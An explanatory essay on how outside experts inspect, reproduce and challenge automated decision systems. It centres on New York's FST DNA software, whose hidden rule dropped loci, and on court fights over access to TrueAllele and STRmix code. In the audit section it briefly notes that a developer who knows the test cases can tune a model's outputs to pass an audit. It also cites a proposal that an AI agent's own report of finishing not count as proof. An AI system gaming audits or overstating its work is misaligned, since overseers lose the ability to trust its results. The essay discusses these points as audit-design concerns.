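# What makes the results of automated reasoning systems checkable by outside experts

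## What an outside expert checks in an automated system

Automated reasoning systems are programs and trained models that take in information and produce answers other people rely on. Computer scientists often use the phrase more narrowly, for programs that prove theorems. In the broad sense, it also covers software that computes how strongly a DNA sample implicates a suspect, calculates a household's tax bill, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending or lays out a computer chip. Few people who rely on such answers could check them, and the people best placed to check them often built the system. An outside expert is a qualified person who did not build the system and does not answer to its maker or operator, such as a statistician working for the defence in a criminal trial or an academic trying to repeat a company's published result.

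An outside expert can *inspect* a system, which means reading how it works, or *verify* a result, which means establishing that it is right. The expert can also *reproduce* a result, either by running the same system on the same input or by rebuilding the system from its description, or *challenge* a particular result by showing that it is wrong. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. For example, an expert can reproduce a wrong answer, or read every line of a program without learning whether it produced a given answer.

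### Source code and learned models

An ordinary program begins as source code, instructions written in a form people can read. To make a bank's computer reject applicants with heavy debts, a programmer writes a line of code with that rule, and a reviewer can later find the line.

Finding a flaw by reading the code is hard once a program runs to many thousands of lines. In *Accountable Algorithms*, an article by computer scientists and legal scholars, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, yet nobody noticed it for two years. Commercial tools built to find that class of error also missed it. A program's output can also depend on things outside its code. Many programs use the time of day as the starting value for their random numbers, so they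 give a different output on each run, and nobody can reproduce an old output without knowing when the program started. Such a program lacks determinism, the property of always giving the same output for the same input.

A learned model gets its rule from training rather than from a programmer. Developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and collect examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether each borrower repaid. In the most common method, a training program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the known answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this, usually until the error stops falling by much. The final weights determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

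A machine-learning system also has source code for its training program, but a reviewer learns little from reading it because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, it shows the learning method and not the rule that emerged from the data. That rule is in the weights. A reader can work out what a line of code means from that line and the ones around it, whereas a single weight in a large network usually has no particular meaning. Each weight is used in the calculation for many different inputs, and its effect on any given input depends on the values of the other weights.

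### One refused loan, three systems

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank's file shows debts of £12,900 and eight months in the current job. In the simplest case, the bank's program is a written rule of three lines:

```
if income is below 18,000: refuse
if debt is more than 40% of income: refuse
otherwise: approve
```

The debts come to 43% of income, so the second line applies. Inspecting this system takes a few seconds, and reproducing the answer takes one division. Verification also requires a specification, which is a separate statement of what the program is supposed to do. If the bank's lending policy excludes student loans from "debt" and the program counts them, the refusal may be wrong even though the program ran as written. Without the policy, a reviewer can confirm only that the refusal follows from the code. The applicant can also challenge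 the input. If a bank statement shows that £2,000 of the debt was no longer owed at the time of the application, the true figure is £10,900, or 36% of income, and the same three lines approve the loan.

Suppose the bank instead uses a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a training program derived from past loans. The first question is whether the applicant's debt exceeds 37% of income. If it does, the bank refuses only applicants who have been in their job for less than 14 months. If it doesn't, the bank refuses only applicants who earn under £16,500. A tree this small is an interpretable model, a learned model simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The reviewer can trace the applicant's path by hand and see that the corrected debt figure would again lead to approval.

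No one at the bank chose the 14-month cutoff, so there may be no policy to compare it with. The training program selected it because it separated good borrowers from bad ones in the past loans better than other cutoffs did. To judge whether it is sensible, the reviewer needs the records of those loans. They might show that 620 earlier borrowers ended up at the same point of the tree and 211 of them, about a third, failed to repay, but that most of those 211 worked at one factory that closed. That would be a good reason to challenge the refusal, and the reviewer could not have found it by reading the tree alone.

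In the last version, the bank uses a network with a billion weights. It turns the application into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and puts out an estimated chance of default of 0.31. The bank refuses anyone above 0.20. A reviewer who has the weights can inspect every one, but printed at 5,000 to a page they would fill 200,000 pages. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 32 years to do a billion. A computer can repeat the calculation in a moment, so it is easy to reproduce the result by re-running the network. Retraining the network may not reproduce it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that the same training data can lead to many different models, which may differ substantially in accuracy, fairness or robustness, and that knowing the training procedure does not settle which model comes out, so a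 retrained network might approve this applicant.

The reviewer can still challenge the input. Suppose correcting the debt to £10,900 lowers the network's estimate to 0.24, which is still a refusal. With three years in the job instead of eight months, it drops to 0.19. An applicant might find it useful to know how the output changes, but these changes are not a reason for the refusal. Kroll and colleagues note that two similar inputs can get different treatment because somebody programmed a special case, because the inputs belong in different categories, or because the rule is very sensitive to small changes. It is hard to tell which from the outputs alone.

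### Checking a system and checking an output

Checking whether a system is right in general requires different evidence from checking whether a particular answer is right. Suppose the bank runs a validation study, which tests its network on cases where the correct answer, called the ground truth, is known independently of the system. The network predicts the outcome correctly for 9,000 of 10,000 old loans. The applicant still can't tell from the study whether this refusal is more like the 9,000 correct predictions or the 1,000 errors. Nobody will find out whether this person would have repaid, because the bank never made the loan. For the same reason, the study leaves out everyone the bank refused, and its 10,000 cases are all people who received loans.

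More generally, systems are hard to check because most accept far more inputs than anyone could test. Reading the code can reduce the number of tests needed. For example, the three-line rule treats a debt of 41% exactly like a debt of 90%, so a single test covers the whole range. Reading a billion weights doesn't let an expert rule out tests in this way. Kroll and colleagues conclude that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its builders designed it to guarantee that property, for instance by supplying a machine-checkable proof that the code meets its specification.

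An individual answer is far easier to check than the system behind it when the answer comes with a certificate, which is extra output that lets anyone confirm the answer without trusting the system. Some decisions, such as loan refusals, come without a certificate.

An outside expert may also check whether an operator followed its own rules. Even if a bank publishes a good rule, an applicant may still wonder whether the bank applied it. Kroll and colleagues use the term *procedural regularity* for the condition that an authority made each decision under an announced set of rules, consistently applied. Publishing source code does not establish this, and neither do log files, because whoever controls the computer can rewrite them. Kroll and colleagues propose building systems that can prove procedural regularity by having the operator declare the process before using it, in a form that others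 can verify afterwards. They acknowledge that the rule itself could still be a bad one.

### What the system is like and what its owner allows

Some obstacles to review come from the system and others from its owner. In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which people use it. An owner can end secrecy by handing over files, and hiring an expert deals with illiteracy, but neither step makes a model with a billion weights understandable.

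An owner may allow black-box testing, in which auditors feed inputs to a system and judge the outputs without looking inside, or white-box access, which lets them examine the source code or the weights. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. They want auditors to be able to at least query the finished model, because its behavior in a test is evidence about that specific model, whereas training data or a design document fits many possible models. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, worry about relying on black-box access alone. The findings depend on which queries the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. The two papers disagree less than their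 titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions and that some audits need more access.

The social media platform X has given outside experts partial access to its system by voluntarily publishing much of the code that selects posts for users' timelines, about 615,000 lines. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced each decision back from the finished timeline through the code, until it was either explained or depended on something outside the release. The audit found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. The release shows both the logic and the numbers for some components, but only the logic for others. For example, the code scales down posts from accounts a user does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, which the live system may override.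 For the remaining components, a reader can see only a call to an outside service, or only a name. Most of the components that filter and rank posts are in these last two groups.

X could close many of those gaps by publishing a few more files. But some of the gaps involve Grok, X's own large language model, which is now used in moderation and ranking. If X released Grok's weights, reviewers could run and probe the model, but the added access would not make it readable, just as with the lender's billion-weight model.

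### Records of the whole decision

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. This is partly true even of the bank's network, because people picked the training data, set the cut-off at 0.20 and decided to use a network, and a reviewer can ask them why.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) make those human choices the main object of review, an idea from Cobbe and Singh (2020). They treat an automated decision as a process with human and technical parts that starts before the decision and continues after it. An explanation of the model covers only part of this process, and they think it often gives too little information for proper oversight. They ask for *reviewability*, which means that organisations should keep records of the whole process so that others can examine both the process and individual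 decisions. They divide the process into four stages (commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions, and investigating them afterwards) and ask what to record at each. The recorded information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it.

The refused applicant's case shows why this might matter more than an explanation. "Your debts were too high a share of your income" correctly explains how the three-line rule reached its answer, but it doesn't help anyone find the mistake, which was an out-of-date figure in the bank's file. A record of where the figure came from, and on what date, would expose the error. So would a note that a loan officer had the power to correct the figure and did not check it. The model contains neither, however readable it is.

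The idea comes from administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. American courts, for example, judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. Cobbe and colleagues left the format of the records to future guidance, and Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, uses the same principle to fill that gap. For Brandes, a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain a decision, see the limits of what it settles, derive it again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Brandes turns this into ten questions and tries them on the European Union's public database of content-moderation decisions. The database's standard form answers four of the ten in full and two in part. The four it leaves out include whether anyone could derive the decision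 again and how to contest it. In a sample of 25 entries, only two had free text that touched on any of those four questions. The sample is small, and a language model coded it, with Brandes checking the results.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs. For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) proposes records that tie each of an agent's obligations to evidence that others can check independently, so that the agent's own report that it has finished does not count as proof.

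All of this depends on honest records, and Brandes concedes that a false record can pass every automatic check in the scheme. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, most of them with five years' experience or less. Of their organisations, 87% automatically recorded the system's activity, and half of all respondents said that record-keeping had improved their organisation. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered records in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed them back after the audit.

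## What reading the source code of New York's DNA program revealed

Between 2011 and the end of 2016, New York City's crime lab, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in about 1,350 criminal cases. Lab staff designed FST, and consultants wrote it as ordinary source code. For more than five years, the lab refused to let any outside expert read that code. The first outside expert to read it found that it discarded part of the evidence under a rule the lab had never disclosed.

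### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A DNA profile is a short list of numbers. Analysts at the lab examined 15 standard positions on the genome, called loci, where a short pattern in the DNA repeats. Geneticists call the number of repeats an allele. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, so a person might be 9, 10 at one locus and 14, 14 at another. Mixtures of several people's DNA are harder to interpret, as Judge Mark Dwyer explains in a 2019 opinion, *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson*. A clean sample from one person has at most 30 alleles, and an analyst can compare them directly with a suspect's. A gun that three people have handled may carry up to 90, often with no sign of which alleles belong together.

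Traces from crime scenes are also often small or degraded. Some alleles then fail to show up in the lab's results (*drop-out*), so a suspect's allele can be missing even though he touched the gun. Stray alleles that no contributor left may also appear (*drop-in*). Analysts used to report such results vaguely, for example by saying that a person "could not be excluded". Probabilistic genotyping software instead calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the lab's data are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown, unrelated person did.

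The simplest calculation has one contributor and one locus. Suppose the suspect has alleles 9 and 10, the sample shows only a 9, and 10% of the population's alleles at this locus are 9s. Suppose also that each allele has a 20% chance of dropping out.

- If the suspect left the sample, his 10 dropped out and his 9 did not. The probability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- If someone else left it, that person may have two 9s, as 1% of people do. At least one of the two shows up 96% of the time, which gives 0.01 × 0.96 = 0.0096.
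- Or the other person has one 9 and some different allele that dropped out. About 18% of people have such a pair (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which gives 0.18 × 0.16 = 0.0288.

The likelihood ratio is 0.16 divided by 0.0384 (the sum of the last two figures), or about 4.2. The data are about four times as probable if the suspect left the sample as if he didn't. The formula, simplified here by leaving out drop-in, comes from *Exploratory data analysis for the interpretation of low template DNA mixtures* (Haned, Slooten and Gill, 2012). The ratio depends heavily on the assumed drop-out rate. At 1% instead of 20%, the same data give 0.84, which slightly favours the suspect, because his 10 is less likely to have dropped out.

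FST made a more elaborate calculation of this kind at each locus and multiplied the results together. It did this four times, using allele frequencies for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations, and the lab reported the lowest of the four ratios. The report also described a ratio from 1 to 10 as "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, up to 100 as "moderate", up to 1,000 as "strong", and above 1,000 as "very strong". Ratios below 1 supported the defence on a matching scale.

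When a lab mixes a sample itself, it knows whose DNA is in it, so it can tell whether a likelihood ratio falls on the right side of 1. But Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that forensic scientists generally hold that there is no ground truth for the ratio itself. If FST returns 156 for a true contributor, no experiment can show that it should have returned 90. Confidence in the figure has to come from the statistical model and the software that implements it.

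### Five years of refusals

In 2010 a subcommittee of New York's forensic science commission voted unanimously to recommend FST without having seen its source code. When defence lawyers later asked for the code, the lab called it proprietary and refused to release it, even under a protective order that would have barred experts from sharing what they saw. The lab also withheld the working program. Most trial judges admitted FST results anyway, but Judge Dwyer excluded them in 2015 because he found no consensus among forensic scientists in FST's favour. One point in dispute was whether a "black box" that only its creators could fully evaluate was good science.

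The first order to hand over the code came in a federal gun case, *United States v. Johnson*. Police had found two guns in an apartment where Kevin Johnson sometimes stayed. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for his DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* recounts that Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the source code was relevant. The defence received it under a protective order. Its expert, Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a private forensics firm in Ohio, concluded that the correctness of FST's behaviour "should be seriously questioned". However, the public could read only heavily redacted versions of his affidavits.

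Johnson pleaded guilty. The lab replaced FST with a commercial program, STRmix, at the start of 2017, and attributed the switch to changing FBI standards. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, which the lab did not oppose, and ProPublica published the code.

### The rule that removed loci

Adams had found a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval. It ran before the likelihood ratio was final and did roughly this:

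```
for each locus:
    for each of the four populations:
        add up the frequencies of all alleles seen in the evidence
        if the total is 0.97 or more:
            remove the locus from the whole calculation
```

*Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) describes the same rule from the published code. If the total reached 97% in any one population, FST removed the locus from all four calculations without any indication that it had done so.

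Totals that high are not rare, since two or three people can easily have most of the common alleles at a locus between them. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) lists other causes, including drop-in and the pooling of alleles from repeated tests of one sample. The total can also exceed 100% if a program uses minimum frequencies, which treat very rare alleles as slightly more common than they are. In a calculation like the one above, alleles not seen in the sample get whatever share is left over (90% in the example), so a total above 100% makes that share negative. The lab may have been trying to avoid this, and Matthews and colleagues also think the function was a workaround for other problems in the program.

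Such a locus can still tell suspects apart, even though a sample with nearly every common allele in it matches almost everybody. Suppose a two-person mixture shows alleles 8, 9 and 11, with frequencies of 60%, 13% and 25%. These add up to 98%, so FST drops the locus. Ignoring drop-out and drop-in, two unknown people would produce exactly these three alleles with probability 0.229. A suspect with two 8s can be a contributor only if the other person has a 9 and an 11, as 6.5% of people do. The likelihood ratio is 0.065 / 0.229, or 0.28, which is evidence against his having contributed, even though his allele is in the sample. For a suspect with a 9 and an 11, the other person needs only an 8 and any one of the three alleles. About 82% of people qualify, so the ratio is 3.6.

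Dropping the locus has the same effect as giving both suspects a ratio of 1 there. That helps the suspect with the 9 and the 11 and hurts the one with two 8s. If the other 14 loci gave the suspect with two 8s a ratio of 300, the lab would report "strong" support for the prosecution, but including the dropped locus would lower the ratio to 85, which is only "moderate" support.

The lab published its validation study of FST in a forensic genetics journal in 2012. In the next article in that issue, Haned and colleagues warned that ignoring a locus where the suspect's profile does not fit the sample treats it as neutral and may be "very anti-conservative", meaning unfair to the suspect. FST's rule took no account of the suspect's profile, but it set loci to neutral in the same way.

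### A change made after validation

The validation study used 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA that the lab had made itself, some from blood and cheek swabs and some from objects that several people had handled. The state approved FST based on that study, and casework began in April 2011. Almost immediately, the lab found a problem in the program's mathematics that could skew results. In an affidavit reported by ProPublica, Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the lab, said the lab took FST offline, rewrote parts of it and resumed casework that summer after a "performance check" but without another full validation. The lab did not tell the state commission.

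Adams, Lorenz and colleagues report that the performance check compared the old and new versions on 12 samples. Only two samples lost a locus, and each lost just one. The lab added four samples to the check in 2013, and none of those lost any. A check this small could show that the program still ran and gave similar answers on those samples, but it was a poor test of the new rule.

The lab's written descriptions did not change either. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021), a statement for a later court case, notes that the lab submitted its validation article after the modification and mentioned neither the defect nor the fix. The manual that analysts worked from, the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (2016), does not mention the 97% rule. It includes an instruction to enter data from all loci for samples with very little DNA, because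 FST already allows for drop-out and drop-in, and it explains that FST skips a locus if the profile of the suspect or another known person is incomplete there. The 2021 edition also omits the rule, although the code had been public for four years.

### The laboratory's defence and the measurements

In June 2017 Lien argued that the lab did not have to submit the change to the commission because it "did not affect the methodology of the program". The lab also called Adams's criticisms stylistic rather than substantive, and maintained that FST's calculations were reliable.

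Matthews and colleagues tested this by running the published code on the lab's own validation mixtures, once with the function on and once with it off. With the function on, FST dropped at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures (23.7%). The team included Adams and two public defenders, so it was not neutral, but anyone can repeat the comparison with the same code.

They first made 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and the people whose DNA was in them. The verbal label changed in 36 of these, or 2.9%. In 24 of the 36 the change favoured the defence, so the function also weakened correct evidence for the prosecution. They then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had contributed nothing, making 28,000 comparisons in all. From plots of the raw ratios, they concluded that the function made true contributors look less involved and non-contributors look more involved.

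The label changes were less one-sided. Among non-contributors, about 0.4% of comparisons changed label, with 73 changes favouring the defence and 43 the prosecution, according to the paper's table. Five comparisons, involving four people, became false inclusions when the function was on, meaning that the ratio wrongly indicated that the person had contributed. But in the same table five others stopped being false inclusions (the paper's text gives four), so the total was 23 with or without the function. The paper contrasts its false-inclusion rate of 0.08% with the 0.03% in the lab's validation study. The function cannot explain that gap, because the rate was the same with it switched off. A more likely reason is that all 40 mixtures had triggered the rule.

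The figures are hard to reconcile with Lien's argument. The lab had described a method that used the data from every locus, but the revised program ignored some of those data in almost a quarter of the lab's own test mixtures. The lab's broader claim that FST was reliable holds up better against this criticism, since most labels stayed the same and false inclusions did not become more common overall. But the change could still matter to a defendant with a borderline result. Of the 294 non-contributor ratios that fell between 0.001 and 1,000 in at least one version, 39% changed label. Matthews and colleagues call the number of affected samples modest and found no evidence that the lab had meant to disadvantage the defence. They blame careless fixes and a failure to consider how those fixes could affect defendants.

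### What the reviewers could and could not establish

The function was easy to understand once someone was allowed to read it. Its name describes what it does, and a comment above it states the rule in plain English. Unlike the Heartbleed flaw, this rule did what its programmer intended. Adams could recognise it as a problem because the lab's descriptions of its method in testimony and publications served as a specification.

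An expert with only the working program might have discovered the rule by changing the alleles at one locus and noticing that the ratio stayed the same, but only if they had a reason to try this and chose the right locus.

Reading the code showed that FST could discard evidence helpful to a defendant, but finding out how often it did so required running the program. Adams and Matthews argue that a reviewer needs code that compiles into a working program, along with its libraries, build instructions and the freedom to install analysis tools. They put effective reading speed at about 200 lines an hour. A reviewer who can run the program can also step through a calculation and watch the values change. Even with the full code, FST needed a database and a custom Windows service to run. It was built for one case at a time, so the researchers had to write scripts to feed it hundreds of samples.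 The lab had never published the validation data and had released them only on paper, after litigation, so the defence had to scan the pages and transcribe part of them.

The lab has still not released the code it used before the 2011 changes, so Matthews and colleagues imitated it by switching off one function in a later version, FST 2.5. If the lab made other changes that affected the ratios, their comparison would miss them. If the commission had received a dated log of changes, it would have known in 2011 that the program it had approved was no longer the one in use, and it could have asked for a new validation study without reading any code.

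Publishing the code also allowed experts to re-examine old cases. Lab reports did not show when FST had dropped a locus, so defendants could not have known to ask about it. An expert with the original allele data can now run a case with and without the dropped locus.

Reading the code cannot settle every dispute about an FST result, because some inputs were human judgements. Before running the program, an analyst had to decide how many people had contributed to the sample, and FST calculated the ratio assuming that number was right. In one of the cases before Dwyer, the lab decided on three contributors to the DNA on Johnnie Jackson's gun, and FST returned a ratio of 52.4 million. When the lab later re-analysed the mixture with STRmix, the result was four contributors, one more than FST could handle.

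## Testing TrueAllele and STRmix without reading their code

New York's crime lab replaced FST with STRmix, which two public institutes in New Zealand and South Australia had developed. The main competitor of STRmix is TrueAllele, a product of the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, invented TrueAllele and testifies about its results. Like FST, both programs calculate a likelihood ratio for a mixed DNA sample. FST considered only which alleles appeared, while TrueAllele and STRmix also consider how strong the signal for each allele is.

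Nathaniel Adams, who found FST's undisclosed rule, has also read STRmix's source code under protective orders in federal cases. Cybergenetics has resisted requests for TrueAllele's code for more than a decade, and offers the working program instead. *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, a court statement from January 2022, lists 21 cases in which American courts refused to order the code's release, 14 of them after hearing expert testimony. The two sides disagree about whether black-box testing can replace reading the code.

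### The developer's case for testing

Perlin argues that scientists test a program's reliability by running it on data and judging the results. By the time of his statement, Cybergenetics and other groups had completed more than forty validation studies of TrueAllele without using the source code, and peer-reviewed journals had published eight of them. Five of those used laboratory-made mixtures, and three used samples from real cases.

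Cybergenetics has published the core mathematics of TrueAllele in papers and patents, the earliest from 1995. Perlin counts at least ten other groups that have built software on the same approach. Defendants can run TrueAllele over the internet at no charge, but they don't get the source code. Neither do crime labs, which pay a base licence fee of $40,000. Perlin adds that forensic labs depend on other programs whose code they have never seen, such as Microsoft Excel.

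The comparison with Excel is weak because Excel has a vast number of users, any of whom can check a sum by hand. Adams and Matthews argue that faults take longer to surface in a program with few users, and that an analyst would struggle to check the output of DNA software by hand.

Perlin also argues that a competitor with the code could copy TrueAllele, on which Cybergenetics has spent two decades and millions of dollars. He doubts that protective orders are enough, because a court can't undo a leak. That may be a good reason to limit who sees the code, but it has no bearing on whether testing is an adequate substitute for reading it.

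### What the critics want to see

In *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews*, a statement for the defence in the federal case *United States v. Ellis*, Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) accept that the validation studies are some evidence for TrueAllele's statistical method, but object that programmers can make mistakes when they turn a correct method into code. They give the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. If it stores the total in a format whose largest value is 4,294,967,295, it is right for *n* = 92,672 but wrong for *n* = 92,689, where the total should be 4,295,671,705. A counter of this type usually starts again from zero when it overflows, so the program would print 704,409. Testing thousands of values of *n* below 92,672 would not reveal the error.

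Heimdahl and Matthews argue that a crane that has lifted a heavy boat can be trusted with a lighter one, but a program that gives the right answer for 3,000 and for 5,000 might still fail at 4,000. This somewhat overstates the problem for statistical software, where small changes in the input mostly produce small changes in the output. But their point applies fully wherever the code contains a threshold, such as the 97% cutoff at which FST dropped a locus.

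Software engineers ask for two types of evidence. *Validation* tests whether a system meets its users' needs, and *verification* tests whether it was built to its specification. Heimdahl and Matthews argue that the TrueAllele studies address only validation. Evidence for verification would be in the company's internal files, which include the specification, design documents, test plans, bug reports and the code itself. Heimdahl and Matthews also want *traceability*, which means records linking each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that exercise it. For example, if the program is required to assign a minimum frequency to very rare alleles, a reviewer could use these records to find the relevant lines of code and see whether anyone had tested them.

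Developers of aircraft software already work this way. Their standard, DO-178C, requires evidence that tests cover the requirements and that some test has executed every line of code. Heimdahl and Matthews think software that can help send an innocent person to prison belongs in the same class, and they point to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems. Developers who follow it carry out a *hazard analysis*, in which they work out how a system could fail and how much harm each failure would do. The requirements become stricter as the potential harm increases. For TrueAllele, the obvious hazard is a high ratio for someone who never touched the evidence.

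The critics also want people outside the company to check the program. Heimdahl and Matthews reviewed the 39 documents that the prosecution had supplied as validation studies. The prosecution's file listed nine of them as peer-reviewed articles, and Perlin was an author of seven. Peer reviewers judge whether a journal should publish a paper, which is different from inspecting a program. The two experts also asked to run the code line by line on the data from Ellis's case. That would be more relevant than another general study because it would check the one result that mattered to Ellis.

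### How STRmix's faults came to light

Both sides can cite STRmix's record. Its developers publish a list of coding faults, and by the end of January 2021 they had disclosed 14 that affected likelihood ratios in versions released for casework. Heimdahl and Matthews cite an Australian newspaper report that one of these faults affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland and led to new ratios in 24 of them.

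Perlin quotes a paper in which STRmix's developers wrote that they had detected every fault they had found from the program's output, not its source code. When a result differed from a known control, they searched the relevant section of code for the cause. They thought it would be nearly impossible to spot subtle errors just by looking at code.

This is good evidence that testing finds faults. But the developers had the code when they traced each discrepancy to its cause, and a defence expert with only the working program could not have done that. Some of the faults also went undetected until labs were using the software on real evidence. Adams and Matthews note that such programs had already passed validation under the forensic profession's guidelines before the defects were found. And a list of faults found by testing can't show how many testing missed. FST's 97% rule, for example, became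 known only when an outside expert read the code.

A similar episode occurred with TrueAllele in February 2014, when Cybergenetics changed the part of the program that computes the final ratio. According to Perlin, the old calculation could understate a match by about a factor of ten. An understated match generally helps the defendant, and Perlin describes the change as an improvement in speed, accuracy and generality rather than a repair. But journals had already published four of the eight peer-reviewed studies by then, so a program can evidently do well in validation studies while some of its ratios are off by a factor of ten.

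### Ten lines an hour and six defects per thousand

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code in MATLAB, a programming language for mathematics. Perlin supposes that a reviewer reads ten lines an hour:

```
170,000 lines / 10 lines per hour  = 17,000 hours
17,000 hours / 2,000 hours a year  = 8.5 working years
```

Perlin cites no study for his estimate of reading speed. He says only that a few dozen lines of dense mathematical code can take hours to decipher. Adams and Matthews use a rate of 200 lines an hour, from a 2009 study of code reviews. At that rate, one person would need 850 hours, or about five months, to read TrueAllele. TrueAllele may well be slower to read than the code in that study, so the actual time could fall between the two estimates.

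Both calculations assume that a reviewer reads everything once, from the first line to the last. Adams and Matthews say that thorough inspections don't work like that, because reviewers also run the program and use tools that search the code for common types of error. The 8.5-year figure also doesn't show by itself that a review would be pointless. Cybergenetics had used TrueAllele in more than 1,000 criminal cases by 2022, and it might be reasonable to spend several years checking a program on which so many cases depend.

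By late 2026, AI code auditing has made Perlin's figure much less persuasive. An AI model can read a program of this length in hours or days, explain what each part does and write tests for it. An expert could ask it to list every place where the program discards data or applies a threshold, which would have made FST's 97% rule easy to find.

The expert would still have to confirm each finding by running the program, because models miss some faults and report others that aren't there. A model also can't compare the code with a specification that the company has kept secret. A strict protective order would probably forbid a reviewer to upload the code to an AI company's servers, but the reviewer could instead run a model with published weights on a computer that has no internet connection. None of this helps an expert who cannot get the code.

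The figure critics cite most also has problems. Heimdahl and Matthews quote a 1999 encyclopaedia article that says professional programmers average six defects per 1,000 lines. At that rate, TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would contain about 1,020 defects. But the article counts defects in code as programmers write it, and Cybergenetics says it tested and refined the program for ten years before using it in criminal cases. If testing had removed 95% of the defects, 51 would remain. Some of those might only misalign a column in a report, and we can't tell from the average how many would change a likelihood ratio.

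A better source is the company's log of changes to VUIer, the component that calculates and displays TrueAllele's ratios. Adams searched a 46-page version of the log, disclosed in a Nebraska case, and found the word "bug" 101 times. Adams acknowledged that some of the bugs seemed minor, but complained that the log did not include how they were found or how their fixes were confirmed. The log shows that TrueAllele has had faults, which the 1,020 figure only makes likely. Neither is evidence that a particular defendant's ratio is wrong.

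### Pickett, Caneiro and Anderson

Courts have disagreed about how much access the defence should get. In *State v. Pickett*, in February 2021, a New Jersey appeals court held that Corey Pickett had shown the particular need required to see TrueAllele's source code before a hearing on the program's reliability. It ordered access to the code under a protective order, together with records of the program's testing, design, bugs and changes.

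Four years later, another New Jersey court ruled on reliability itself. After twelve days of testimony and argument and more than 180 exhibits, the trial judge in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025), admitted STRmix results against a man charged with four murders. Heimdahl and Adams testified for the defence. Lemieux was unimpressed that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review of STRmix essential when none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had gone no further than looking at the supporting documents and finding them lacking.

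The criticism is fair, but a full review is a lot to ask of one defence team. At, say, $300 an hour, 850 hours of reading would cost $255,000. Lemieux did accept that the prosecution had to prove the program reliable even if the defence had not proved it unreliable. The hearing covered two versions of STRmix, after the state's supreme court added the newer one. FST's trouble began with a change made after validation, so it makes sense to treat a new version as needing its own evidence.

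The most authoritative ruling so far on TrueAllele came from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Police in Pennsylvania had found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID. The state lab could not interpret the mixed DNA on the gun. TrueAllele returned a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson, who pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal against the use of that result. Writing for the court in March 2026, Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, upheld the decision to admit it without giving the defence the source code. The defence had received, or had the chance to use:

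- a description of TrueAllele's algorithm
- a computer running TrueAllele
- the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson, and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory
- records of tests on VUIer and on the server that separates mixtures into individual profiles
- a log of changes to the source code, including bug fixes
- TrueAllele's calculations in the case, and the results of five other programs on the same data.

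This is far more than defendants had in the FST cases, and an accurate log of changes might have revealed FST's 97% rule. Bove also suggests that the defence could have compared TrueAllele's records with the source code of the other five programs, but reading another program's code is a poor way to find a mistake in TrueAllele's.

Bove was applying the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, under which a federal judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. Judges consider whether anyone can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards govern it and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Bove stresses that reliability is a lower bar than correctness. It was enough that the defence could have run experiments to show that TrueAllele did not work as described. Bove writes that *Daubert*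 "is not a criminal discovery device", so it gave Anderson no right to search the code for errors. *Pickett* was a ruling on discovery under state law, which partly explains why the two courts could reach opposite results about the same program.

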